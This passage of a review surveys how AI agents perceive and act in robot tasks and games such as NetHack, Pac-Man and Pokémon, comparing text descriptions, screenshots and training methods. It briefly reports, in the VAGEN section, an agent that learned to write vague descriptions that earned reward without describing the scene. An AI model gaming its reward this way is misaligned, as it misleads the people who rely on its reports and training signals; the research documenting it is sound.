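A second check simulates the whole movement in a reconstruction of the scene, with cylinders in place of the objects. The arm moves only if the path is within its reach and free of collisions. Hong and colleagues tested the system on a real robot, with ten trials for each of four pouring tasks. They compared it with a hand-written script and with the same language model free to choose the order of its actions.

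| Task | Full system | Script | Model chooses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

These figures don't show how many errors the checks caught, because the version in the last column used the same checks. In tests of the recovery measures, average success fell to 25% without retries and to 40% without a return to a safe position between risky stages. Many failures were temporary, for instance when the planning software found no way to reach one grasp but could find another on a second attempt.

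The reconstruction repeats any errors in the detector's positions. In another test, the robot put fruit in a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, a position error near the edge of the camera's view caused a collision. The planned path had been clear in the reconstruction, where the fruit was in the wrong place.

In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning*, Siburian, Shirai and colleagues (2025) describe a system that converts an image and an instruction into a formal list of objects, facts and goals. Conventional software then searches for a sequence of actions and for arm movements to carry it out. If the search fails, the system returns the failure to the language model as text, such as "a_bot failed to equip the knife", followed by the parts that would collide, and the model revises the facts.

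The trials covered five cooking tasks for two robot arms, with nine or ten problems per task. The system's average success rate was 45% without revisions and about 77% with up to three. The hardest task was using one arm to move an object to an occupied spot, which required finding a free place for the obstacle. Even with revisions, the system succeeded in only 40% of attempts at this task.

Their remaining failures included errors in reading the image, such as an apple labelled as a tomato. A motion planner can detect that an arm can't reach an object, but not that the object is mislabelled. Siburian and colleagues also ran plans on real arms but don't report a success rate. The most common problem in those runs was that slicing moved the food, so the robot's next grasp missed.

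### Trying the plan in a copy of the room

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) extends the idea from single movements to whole plans. The program takes the robot's map of a room, finds or generates a 3D model for each object and builds a simulation. A language model predicts what the robot can do with each object, such as open, slice or pick it up. The planner reads the scene as text and proposes a plan, which the program runs in the simulation.

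The planner gets feedback in two ways. If an action is impossible, such as slicing without holding a knife, the simulator returns an error message. A second language model then checks the result by comparing written records of the scene before and after the plan. In one run, it detected that the bell pepper was on top of the cooler instead of inside it.

Each of three planner models attempted five tasks five times, with up to five rounds of feedback:

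| Planner | First plan succeeds | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

With 25 attempts per model, GPT-5 improved from six successes to 22, though in simulation rather than on a robot. Many of the first plans failed because they didn't account for the limits of a one-armed robot, for example by picking up an object before opening the container it was meant to go in. The feedback therefore corrected errors about what the robot could do more than errors about what was in the room.

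A simulation built from the robot's map can't reveal errors in that map. Gauthier and colleagues showed this indirectly in a safety test. They relabelled a plastic toy as a bomb, and the judge warned of an explosion. An accidental mislabel would have entered the simulation in the same way.

### Looking again before and after each action

A system needs new evidence from the scene to detect a false statement about it. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the facts each action depends on before the robot acts, then checks the facts the action should have changed. Before the robot picks up a cup, for example, a vision-language model has to confirm that the cup is on the table and the gripper is empty.

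The program queries the model about each fact with five differently worded questions and takes the majority answer. If the answers conflict, or the model classifies the view as inadequate, the robot moves its camera and the program repeats the questions. If a fact turns out to be false, the program corrects the record and makes a new plan.

Five matching answers about one image can all be wrong. For example, two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong description of a Sokoban board. Moving the camera protects better against such errors because the new view can show what was hidden.

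The researchers ran 100 trials on a real mobile robot, 25 for each of four tasks, including cutting a lemon and fetching a plate from a cluttered table. Something unexpected happened in 72 of the trials. The robot succeeded in 88% of all trials, compared with 76% for OK-Robot, which also uses a vision-language model to handle problems but doesn't seek better views. COWP, the third system, succeeded in 69%. The 12-point lead over OK-Robot is probably real, but with 100 trials each it could be as small as one or two points. Most of the remaining failures came from the arm and gripper.

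A simulated test compared checking before each action with checking after it. Average success over five tasks was 66.5% with both checks, 53.0% with only the check after and 41.5% with only the check before. The check after each action probably mattered more because the researchers had made half of all grasps and cuts fail, and those failures can be seen only afterwards. Asking about concrete facts, such as whether the robot was holding the cup, also worked better than asking whether the action had succeeded.

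### Newer models with direct control of the arm

The strongest models of 2026 can handle more of the steps between seeing a scene and moving the robot. In *VIA* (2026), general coding agents received camera images and controlled a robot without special training. With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, success was 38% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 73% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. On the six simulated table tasks, adding a written list of example positions for the arm to pass through still raised success from 62% to 76% with Claude Code and from 68% to 74% with Codex. *CaP-X* (2026) similarly found that structured feedback on each action made agents that write robot programs more reliable.

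*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with 50 episodes per task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of episodes, the best average among 43 systems, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9%.

Precise positioning remains a weakness. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 4.0% of episodes, compared with 16.75% for DM0.5, the runner-up overall. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) found the same pattern in LIBERO-10, another simulated benchmark, where leading models were fairly good at putting objects in place but struggled with exact spatial arrangements.

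## What training on described scenes changes

Most of the experiments so far kept the model fixed and changed the text, tools or actions it was given. Training changes the model's weights and can leave the descriptions as they are. If the model then succeeds on unseen levels described in the same way, missing information can't explain its earlier failures.

### Learning from an expert or from reward

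Imitation starts with recorded play by a person or a program. At each recorded step, the model reads the description x, and training makes the expert's action a* more probable by reducing

loss = −log P(a* | x)

averaged over all steps. If the model gives the expert's move a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6. At 0.9 it is 0.1. The weakness is that the recordings cover only situations the expert got into. A model that makes a mistake can end up somewhere the expert never went.

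Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The model plays, and training makes the actions from its better episodes more probable. In the Pac-Man study *Where It Breaks*, the model plays 12 episodes from the same starting point, and each episode gets an advantage A, its reward R minus the average of the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R₁₂) / 12

Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss 0, and the model wins three of the 12 episodes. Each win has an advantage of 0.75 and each loss −0.25. Every action in an episode gets that episode's advantage, so a bad move in a winning game also becomes more probable. If the model loses all 12, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing, so a model that never wins needs easier tasks or some other help to start learning.

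### NetHack as a list of changes

*diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) is an early example of imitation. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of NetHack played by AutoAscend, a hand-written program, and took 500,000 stretches of 64 steps from the recordings. They then trained the smallest version of GPT-2 (127 million parameters, released in 2019) to predict the program's actions from the language wrapper's text.

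Most of that text stays the same from one step to the next. The researchers therefore gave the model one full description, followed only by the changes at each later step. They computed these with diff, a standard tool that programmers use to compare two versions of a file. In the potion room, the first step southwest would produce changes like these, where a minus marks a line that has gone and a plus marks a new one:

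```
- effervescent potion very near south southwest
- stairs down near east southeast
+ effervescent potion adjacent south
+ stairs down near east
```

The lines about the 25 rocks and the player's strength don't appear because they haven't changed. A reader could still reconstruct every full description from the first one and the changes. The table shows average NetHack scores in new games. The model in the second row was also trained to predict the next observation.

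| Trained to predict | History as changes | History as full text |
|---|---|---|
| the next action | 1,885 | 31 |
| the next action and observation | 1,094 | 344 |

Part of the gain probably came from shorter text. Lists of changes took roughly a fifth as many tokens as full descriptions, and the best agents used 15 steps of history with changes but only eight with full text. Shorter text can't be the whole explanation, because the lists of changes in BabyAI were two to three times as long as the original descriptions, which are short and change almost entirely at each step. The agent still reached the same final success with at least 25% less training, so marking what has changed apparently makes the text easier to learn from.

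A trained agent can also do badly with adequate information, as the one that scored 31 did. Training an agent to predict observations as well as choose actions raised the score about tenfold with no new information in the prompt, so the first agent had failed to learn to use the text.

The agent that read changes scored 2,766 when trained on twice as many examples. This matched the best earlier neural network, which had learned from about 1,800 times as many of AutoAscend's actions. AutoAscend itself was still far better than any of these networks.

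### Two hours of DOOM

Imitation can work with a much smaller model if the task is narrow enough. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026) trained a network on about two hours of one person's play in the shooting game DOOM. The player stands in a round arena while enemies approach from all sides. A program turned each frame into a grid of 40 by 25 characters, using denser characters for brighter areas, and added the distance to whatever was at each point.

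The researchers compared the network with four large models that had no training on the game. These models received the same character grid, along with the distances written as digits. In a second test, each decision lasted five times as long to give the slower models more time.

| Model | Time per decision | Kills, normal pace | Kills, slower pace | Episodes in each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.03 s | 178 | 10 | 10 |
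| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.9 s | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Nemotron-120B | 8.9 s | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.3 s | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.6 s | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The times are from the normal-pace test. The network's success shows that the text contained enough information to play well in this arena. But the network had several advantages besides training. It was at least 20 times as fast as any of the others, and its lead over Gemini Flash Lite shrank from 22 times as many kills at the normal pace to twice as many at the slower pace. The slower pace also made precise aiming harder for everyone, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

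The large models' prompt listed the possible actions but not the goal of killing enemies, which the network could learn from the recordings. GPT-4o mini mostly turned in place. The large models also split text into tokens that can merge several characters, which disrupts the columns of a character grid, while the network read one character at a time. All the tests used the arena where the network had trained, so they don't show whether it could play any other level.

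### Reinforcement learning in NetHack

The skills that helped untrained models in NetHack also helped during training. Cupiał and colleagues trained two fairly small models by reinforcement learning, using the change in the game's score as the reward. Neither model wrote out its reasoning before acting. In some runs, the model first learned to imitate 1,024 games that a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, had played with skills. The table gives average progress towards winning, on BALROG's scale.

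| Actions | Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | none | 0.12% | 0.29% |
| | reinforcement | 1.54% | 1.94% |
| Both | none | 0.90% | 0.94% |
| | reinforcement | 3.37% | 3.64% |
| Skills | none | 1.59% | 1.49% |
| | reinforcement | 3.45% | 4.36% |
| | imitation | 3.49% | 3.41% |
| | imitation, then reinforcement | 4.46% | 5.25% |

Training improved every combination. Each game used a newly generated dungeon, so the models can't have simply memorised the levels. After both kinds of training, the four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about the same as GPT-5, which averaged 4.64% with the same skills and no training on the game.

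Agents with skills gained more from training than agents with only primitive actions, especially in dungeon depth. Their gain in depth was 7.2 times as large, and agents with both skills and primitive actions gained 8.6 times as much. For progress, the ratios were about 1.5 and 1.7. Agents with only primitive actions still averaged about dungeon level 1.5 after training, so much of their progress probably came from fighting monsters near the entrance and gaining experience levels.

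The comparison also gave each agent the same number of decisions per update rather than the same amount of play, so the agents with skills saw more of the game. This is a real advantage of skills, but it means the agents with primitive actions had both a harder task and less experience to learn from.

### From no wins to 78 in Pac-Man

In the Pac-Man study, researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, to choose up, down, left or right using a character map of the maze and text summaries of the current state and of where the player had been. The model could not choose directions blocked by a wall. It had three extra lives, and to win it had to eat all the ordinary pellets within 512 moves.

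The untrained model won only two of 96 games on the smallest mazes and none on the hardest ones in the training plan. The researchers therefore increased the difficulty in seven stages. The first stage used mazes of seven by seven squares with one ghost and nine pellets, and the last used mazes of 15 by 15 squares with four ghosts and 118 pellets. In the last stage, many training games also restarted from positions saved shortly before the player died.

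Each test used eight mazes set aside from training, with 12 attempts at each. On the hardest stage, the model went from 0 wins in 96 attempts to 78 after 335 updates. The form of the text hadn't changed, so the early failures can't have come from missing information. The model also improved at middle stages it was no longer training on, for example from 83 to 96 wins at stage five.

The figure of 78 is a peak, however. In the same line of training, the model won 77 games after 270 updates, 27 after 305 and 61 after 310. The researchers used the same eight mazes to choose which version to report, and this tends to favour a lucky result. Their records of the training mazes are also incomplete, so they can't fully confirm that none of the test mazes appeared in training.

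Success in training was a poor guide to success in full games. In one batch, the model won all 192 games, but 96 of them started with 15 or fewer pellets left, including 48 with a single pellet. Rewarding the model more often can also make training look more successful than it is. In an earlier run with screenshots, the researchers rewarded partial progress, and the average reward rose from 49 to 126 while wins fell from 15 to 2 out of 96 games.

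### No wins at the next level

The researchers also tested two versions of the model on a harder level that neither had trained on. The mazes were larger, with a different structure and 192 pellets.

| Version | Wins at the hardest trained level | Wins at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| After 270 updates | 77 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| After 310 updates | 61 of 96 | 0 of 96 |

The new level changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change made the model fail. The move limit stayed at 512. In one training batch, the model needed 363 moves on average to eat 118 pellets from a normal start. At that pace, 192 pellets would take about 590 moves, so even a player that never died would usually have run out of moves.

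The immediate problem was losing lives, not the limit. The first version lost all its lives in 92 of the 96 games and the second in 84. The model had evidently not learned to avoid ghosts well enough for the larger mazes. The test counted only complete wins, so a model that ate 150 pellets would score the same as one that ate ten.

### Reading the screen and choosing a route

The researchers then replaced the text map with screenshots. They first trained the part of the model that processes images to copy the screen into a character map, then trained the language part to answer questions about the picture. The share of 531 screenshots that it transcribed without any error rose in three steps:

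| Training | Whole maps without an error |
|---|---|
| Images of one maze size | 48.2% |
| Images of several sizes | 75.5% |
| Several sizes, then questions | 80.4% |

This is a strict test because a map of 25 by 21 squares has 525 chances for error. If errors were independent, a score of 80.4% would mean about one wrong square in 2,400. The final version also correctly copied 51 of 64 maps from an unfamiliar family of mazes and 189 of 216 in unfamiliar sizes. Reading carried over to new mazes much better than playing did, although the two tests used different mazes and measured different things.

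During play, the model no longer chose every step. The harness used the internal game state to propose routes, such as towards some pellets or away from the ghosts, and the model picked one after looking at the screenshot. The researchers varied two of the harness's rules, a safety check on the routes and a rule for when to recompute the route, either after every move or only if danger appeared. Each figure below is the number of wins in 64 games on one map, with three extra lives.

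| Route rule | Safety check | Untrained model | Model trained to read the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | basic | 17 | 40 |
| Recompute | improved | 37 | 59 |
| Stick to it | basic | 27 | 39 |
| Stick to it | improved | 37 | 62 |

The untrained model won 17 games with the original rules. Training alone raised this to 40 and a better safety check alone raised it to 37, so the two helped about equally. Changing the rules for the trained model raised its wins from 40 to 62, and nearly all of that gain came from the better safety check. The training had taught the model to read the screen and answer questions about it, not to choose routes, so its effect suggests that the untrained model had been losing games because of poor perception.

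Most of these wins still depended on the exact ghost positions that the harness read from the game. An early version that worked out the game's state from screenshots and public events won none of its 64 games. In one, the model placed Pac-Man one square too far to the right, and the harness changed a wall in its stored map into floor. The next reading of Pac-Man's position was correct, but the stored map stayed wrong.

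A later version fixed this and won 55 games, compared with 60 for a matched version with access to the internal state. It still lacked information about which way the ghosts were moving. Of 431 recorded positions, the safety check rejected every move it tested in 292. That number fell to 92 when the researchers supplied the true directions. An accurate map of object positions can therefore still omit information the agent needs.

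This screenshot system showed no sign of improving with more reinforcement learning. The model won 55 of 64 games with a small addition trained for three updates, and 50 of 64 when the addition was trained for 20, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Training a model to write its own description

In the Pac-Man harness, transcribing the scene and choosing a route were separate tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *VAGEN*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, with reinforcement learning and varied what it had to write before each action. The table gives success rates on four tasks. The robot task was simulated, and FrozenLake is a grid game in which the player must avoid holes.

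| Written before acting | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Finding objects in 3D rooms | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Free reasoning | 57% | 68% | 67% | 66% |
| Current state, reasoning | 56% | 68% | 74% | 0% |
| Reasoning, predicted next state | 41% | 76% | 62% | 82% |
| Current state, reasoning, prediction | 61% | 71% | 79% | 91% |

The agent did best on three of the four tasks when it wrote both a description of the current state and a prediction. Neither was reliably useful alone. Describing only the current state helped the agent find objects in rooms, but its success rate with the robot arm stayed at zero. Such extreme results may have more to do with training failing to get started, as in Pac-Man, than with the value of the description.

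The best format for the written state depended on the task:

| Format | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 61% | 71% | 91% |
| Coordinates in a fixed structure | 28% | 63% | 94% |
| Character map | 49% | 49% | not tested |

Sentences worked best in the two grid games. A phrase such as "the box is to the right of the player" needs less precision than a coordinate, and the model often couldn't read exact positions from the image. With the robot arm, the prompt already listed the objects' coordinates, so the model could copy them. The three-point lead there is too small to mean much. The robot scores are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that each of the four tasks was run eight times. If so, the lead would amount to a single run.

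The character map's poor result is consistent with the good results from such maps in Craftax, where the model only had to read the map. Here it had to produce one from a picture.

Wang and colleagues also rewarded accurate descriptions directly. A second language model compared what the agent had written with the game's record, and the agent received part of its reward at every turn instead of only at the end. Together, these changes raised success in Sokoban from 61% to 79% and with the robot arm from 91% to 97%. But in some cases the agent learned to write vague statements that earned the reward without describing the particular scene.

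### How far the learning carries over

Other studies also find clear gains but limited transfer. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained models on character maps from several families of games and found that training on a single task improved performance in all six of their standard groups. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained on part of an environment also improve considerably on its other tasks, and that moving from easy to hard tasks helps further.

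Trained agents still succeed less often on harder versions of a task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), their success rate fell as the researchers added boxes to Sokoban or mines to Minesweeper. Agents trained to learn across repeated attempts still outperformed those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, by ten percentage points on the hardest Sokoban levels and five on the hardest Minesweeper levels.

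The strongest evidence of broad transfer comes from screenshots rather than text. In *What Makes a Good Move?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,024 positions from the number puzzle 2048. They tried every move from each position four times, let an untrained copy of the model continue up to a total of ten decisions, and averaged the points gained. In one position, moving left or right earned 24 points at once, but after ten decisions, moving right had gained 144 points on average and moving left only 67. On a scale from 0 for the worst move to 1 for the best, the reward was 1.00 for moving right and 0.33 for moving left.

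This gives each move its own reward, so a later mistake no longer lowers the reward for a good move. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on these positions and tested them on GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 games, including 2048 itself.

| Model | Progress before | Progress after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 13.3% | 36.9% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
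| 4B | 11.3% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 17.6% |
| 9B | 28.8% | 41.8% | 10.0% | 18.4% |

Training on a game of sliding numbered tiles raised the 4B model's progress in running games from 8.2% to 49.7%. The tile game can't have taught it much about jumping over obstacles, so it more likely learned habits that are useful in any of these games. All of them require the same action format, and training gave no reward for an invalid reply. Training also discouraged moves that achieve nothing, such as pressing down again when the tiles can't move. The untrained 4B model made less progress than the 2B one, which suggests that some of its failures had little to do with the games themselves.

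The choice of measure also affects how narrow the learning looks. GameWorld's progress score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, and even the best of the trained models completed fewer than one task in five. The Pac-Man test at the next level counted only wins, so it could have missed a similar partial gain.

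## Long runs of Pokémon with and without text read from the game

Each public run of Pokémon follows a single game for days or weeks, often on a live stream, and the developer sometimes changed the harness while the model was playing. These runs are more like medical case reports than benchmark or training results, which summarise many episodes, most of them short.

In Pokémon's role-playing games, the player explores a large map, catches creatures and uses them in turn-based battles. The player earns eight badges by beating eight gym leaders, and the main story ends with battles against four trainers known as the Elite Four and then a champion. A player who loses a battle returns to the last healing centre and can try again, so mistakes mostly waste time, unlike in NetHack.

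### What the 2025 harnesses supplied

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. The model had a basic memory, screen pixels as input, and commands for pressing buttons and moving around. It won three badges over tens of thousands of interactions. Earlier Sonnet models got stuck near the start, and Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins.

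David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who ran the public stream, gave Claude a way to read the game's memory so that misreading the screen would confuse it less, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Claude pressed a few buttons at a time and saw nothing between one picture and the next, so it got no direct sign that it had walked into a tree. The stream also used an overlay to help Claude interpret the pixel art, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

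Joel Zhang, an independent developer inspired by Claude's stream, started Gemini Plays Pokémon in March 2025. His harness gave Gemini 2.5 Pro selected facts from the game's memory as text, along with a screenshot. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints Google's description of the rest:

- After every 100 turns, a summary replaced the list of past actions. After every 1,000 turns, the harness compressed the summaries again.
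- Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same text and tried to point out mistakes, including hallucinations.
- Another copy specialised in puzzles about pushing boulders, which resemble Sokoban. It worked out its solutions by reasoning through sequences of moves.

Another copy of the model planned routes. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), this copy often had to read more than 100,000 tokens and could find paths of up to 50 actions, and in a few cases up to 150.

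### Two finishes and one missing comparison

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours. Zhang had changed the harness throughout the run, and *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out that he disclosed this on the stream's page. He then stopped changing the harness and started a second run, which took 406.5 hours even though it included a difficult optional dungeon that the first had skipped.

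The halved time can't be attributed to the fixed harness alone, because the second run also used a newer version of the model and a prompt that told it to act as someone who had never played the game. Google calls this run fully autonomous, but the harness already contained tools that Zhang had developed while watching the model struggle in the first run.

Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on tests with real-world images but had trouble using the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen, so the harness had to supply the necessary information as text. Zhang removed the pictures altogether for part of the game, and the model played about as well as before.

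This means the pictures added little once the model had the text. The test doesn't show how much the text helped, because that would require a run with pictures and no text. Google also gives no figures for the test and doesn't say which part of the game it covered. Playing without pictures would be much easier in a stretch of battles, where most decisions depend on names and numbers, than in a maze.

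### A text map of the squares around the player

Zhang and a group of researchers later described this work and extended it. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, explain why their newer experiments still include text: vision-language models have difficulty with fine spatial detail in pictures. Their harness reads the game's memory and draws a character map, with a dot for each square the player can walk on. An invented example, with P for the player, might look like this:

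```
##########
#..?.....#
#....N...#
#...P....#
####..####
```

The # squares are walls, the ? is something to interact with, such as a sign, and the N is another character. The player can leave through the gap in the bottom wall by going straight down. In the screenshot, the model would have to work out from a few pixels of shading which parts of the wall are open.

The map covers a few squares beyond the edge of the screen, although Karten and colleagues present it as information that a person could read off the screen.

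With this map, a screenshot and the buttons, current models can make substantial progress without other help. Karten and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 31 milestones in Pokémon Emerald, ending with the third gym. In 24-hour runs without saved memory or a path-finding tool, the model reached a median of 98% of the milestones, at a cost of $215.

They compared this with a harness that rewrites itself during play. At regular intervals, the same model reviews recent play, looks for problems such as walking in circles, and revises its instructions, notes and helper programs. This version reached all 31 milestones for $130. But self-revision appears to help only if the model is already fairly capable. With Flash-Lite, the weakest model tested, the self-revising versions reached only 3% to 13%, compared with 20% for the simple harness.

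Each condition had at least three runs, so these experiments are better evidence than the single streams. They still don't measure the effect of the text map, because every version included it.

### How many failures a finished game can hide

Zhang's project also finished the hard mode of Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, in August 2025, and Pokémon Crystal that November. In Yellow Legacy, the agent attempted the Elite Four about 20 times. It reached the champion four times and won only the last of those battles.

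An agent can therefore complete the game without being reliable at each stage. As with pass@k, one success in several attempts was enough, though here the agent could also learn between attempts. During the Elite Four battles, it repeatedly rewrote the instructions for its battle adviser, at one point splitting the job among several specialised checks.

The second Blue run, with its fixed harness, finished the game in a single attempt. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, so the run is weak evidence of how often the same agent would finish.

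### False notes and long loops

Accurate text about the current screen doesn't correct an agent's mistaken notes about the rest of the game. When a summary replaces 100 turns of play, the prompt no longer contains the original observations, so the agent can't check the summary against them. The searchable log in the NetHack experiments avoided this problem by keeping every observation.

The Yellow Legacy run passed 172,000 turns. One summary every 100 turns would add up to about 1,700 summaries. If only 1% of them introduced a false statement, the agent would have accumulated about 17 false statements.

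Some false beliefs may come from the model's training. Google thinks telling Gemini to act as a newcomer plausibly reduced its hallucinations in the second Blue run. This is likely because the model was trained on a lot of text about Pokémon, including versions with different details.

Karten and colleagues document one loop in enough detail to show how a false belief lasts. On August 29, 2025, the agent in Yellow Legacy tried to use the move Fly to travel to the Power Plant, which Fly cannot reach. It had trouble with the menus, so it deleted one of its tools and wrote another, called "fly_menu_navigator". It also saved a note to use the new tool and "trust its output".

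The tool never ran because the harness would execute it only if the agent wrote "tool" in the list of buttons to press, and the agent wrote "Down" instead. The harness pressed the down button, and the agent took this to mean that the tool had worked and returned "Down". It sent the same command 842 times.

The loop lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. It ended when the agent noticed that the menu had returned to the town where it started, concluded that the Power Plant wasn't on the list, and walked to the Power Plant instead. Fly has only about a dozen destinations in this game, so one pass through the menu should have taken a few minutes. The paper doesn't explain why it took so much longer, but the screen hardly changed during most of the loop and the agent didn't react.

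One of the agent's false beliefs was about the game's rules and the other was about its own software, and neither came from misreading a picture. A better description of the screen might not have helped, since the agent was already ignoring evidence that nothing was happening, much like the ALFWorld agents that read a true result and kept their false belief. In the middle of the loop, the agent even logged a self-assessment that mentioned confirmation bias. A report from the harness that the tool had not run would have addressed the mistake directly.

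Other long delays began with an untested assumption. In Crystal, the agent spent days on a puzzle in an underground passage because it had skipped a conversation that contained the missing hint. In the same game's lighthouse, the player has to step into a pit to progress. Gemini 3 Pro at first avoided the pits as dangerous, then tried one after its safer ideas had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same harness, made a series of bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the Fog Badge.

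An accurate map shows where a pit is but not whether falling into it is useful, so an agent has to find out by trying. In the early part of Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro needed roughly half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro to reach comparable points. The comparison holds the harness fixed, unlike most of the public runs, but it covers only one game.

Keeping more of the past in the prompt doesn't solve the problem by itself. Google reports that once Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompt grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal. In Yellow Legacy, the agent mostly created new tools within the first 50 to 200 turns of getting stuck. After 500 turns, it stopped creating them and went back to repeating itself.

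### FireRed from the screen alone

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Pokémon Red, using only raw screenshots. The harness supplied no maps, navigation aids or other information from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools.

One finished run shows that a general model no longer needs text from the game's memory to complete a Pokémon game. This agrees with the controlled comparisons, in which the strongest models of 2026 no longer regularly did better with text than with pictures. But Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts the model made or how long the successful one took. It also doesn't report a matching run with text, which might have been faster or more reliable.

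FireRed is also a somewhat different visual test from the 2025 runs, because it was made for a later console with a larger screen and full colour, while Red and Blue use four shades of grey.

A model that plays from the screen alone can also use what it remembers about the game. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu describes an independent run from August 2026 in which each turn consisted of one screenshot and one decision. The run stopped at its limit of 2,000 turns, after 7 hours and 11 minutes. Hu concluded that Fable 5 remembered the route through Sapphire as completely as it remembered FireRed's region.

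A model that already knows the game needs less information from the screen. If it knows that the next gym is in the town to the north, it needs the screen only to find the road and avoid obstacles. Success in a famous game is therefore weaker evidence of visual ability than success in a game with unfamiliar maps would be.

Notes can still help a model that reads the screen well. Anthropic reports that letting Fable 5 save notes in files improved its play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it did for Claude Opus 4.8.

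Recording only whether a model finishes also hides large differences in efficiency. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how quickly agents reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue. The times below assume the game runs at 60 frames per second.

| Player | Frames to first badge | Game time | Relative to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes | 4.0 times |
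| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 times |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 times |

A fourth model, Kimi K3, got stuck early in the game, around when the player receives the Pokédex. The human record is hard to match because its holder had practised the route, but a test that counted only who earned the badge would not show the gap between Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

### Training smaller models on the picture

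Smaller models can learn to play from images too. In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on Super Mario Land, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps to the right and a level often takes more than 100 turns. At each turn, the model received the current screenshot and a fixed prompt, with no history and no text from the game's memory. It wrote a description of the scene, then its reasoning, then the buttons to press.

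The game's memory still played a part in training, because it supplied the reward: the distance Mario moved forward during the turn. To judge a single action, Shi and colleagues added a small network that looks at the screen and estimates how much more progress will follow. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action is

A = progress this turn + estimate after − estimate before

Suppose the network predicts that Mario will move 100 more units. He then jumps, which moves him 20 units, and the network predicts 90 more. The advantage is 20 + 90 − 100 = 10, so training makes that jump more probable. If the jump had left Mario next to an enemy and the second prediction had been 30, the advantage would have been −50. The researchers ignored actions with negative advantages because including them made training less stable.

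In the Pac-Man study, by contrast, every action in an episode shared the same advantage. Methods without the small network improved much less on a test scene from Super Mario Land.

After training, the model got about six times as far as before, averaged over the first five levels. It got about five times as far as GPT-5.4, which is now several versions old and had no training on the game. The result shows that a small model can learn to act on raw pixels over a long episode. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading the screen better and how much from timing jumps better, and the researchers did not train a version on text.

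Karten and colleagues trained Google's open model Gemma-4 to play Pokémon Red. Gemma-4 first learned from recorded games by a stronger Gemini model, but this alone produced no real progress in the game. It then trained in rounds of 256 steps, with the Gemini model correcting the weakest stretches of play and Gemma-4 learning from the corrections. With these rounds, it advanced both from the beginning of the game and from saved positions in the middle, while the untrained model made no progress.

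Each round started where the last one had ended, so the model could get further in the game without becoming more skilled. Replaying the same stretch of the game before and after training would give a clearer measure of learning. The published curves also cover only the five training runs that advanced. Unlike the model trained on Super Mario Land, this one received the text map with every screenshot, so it was not playing from images alone.
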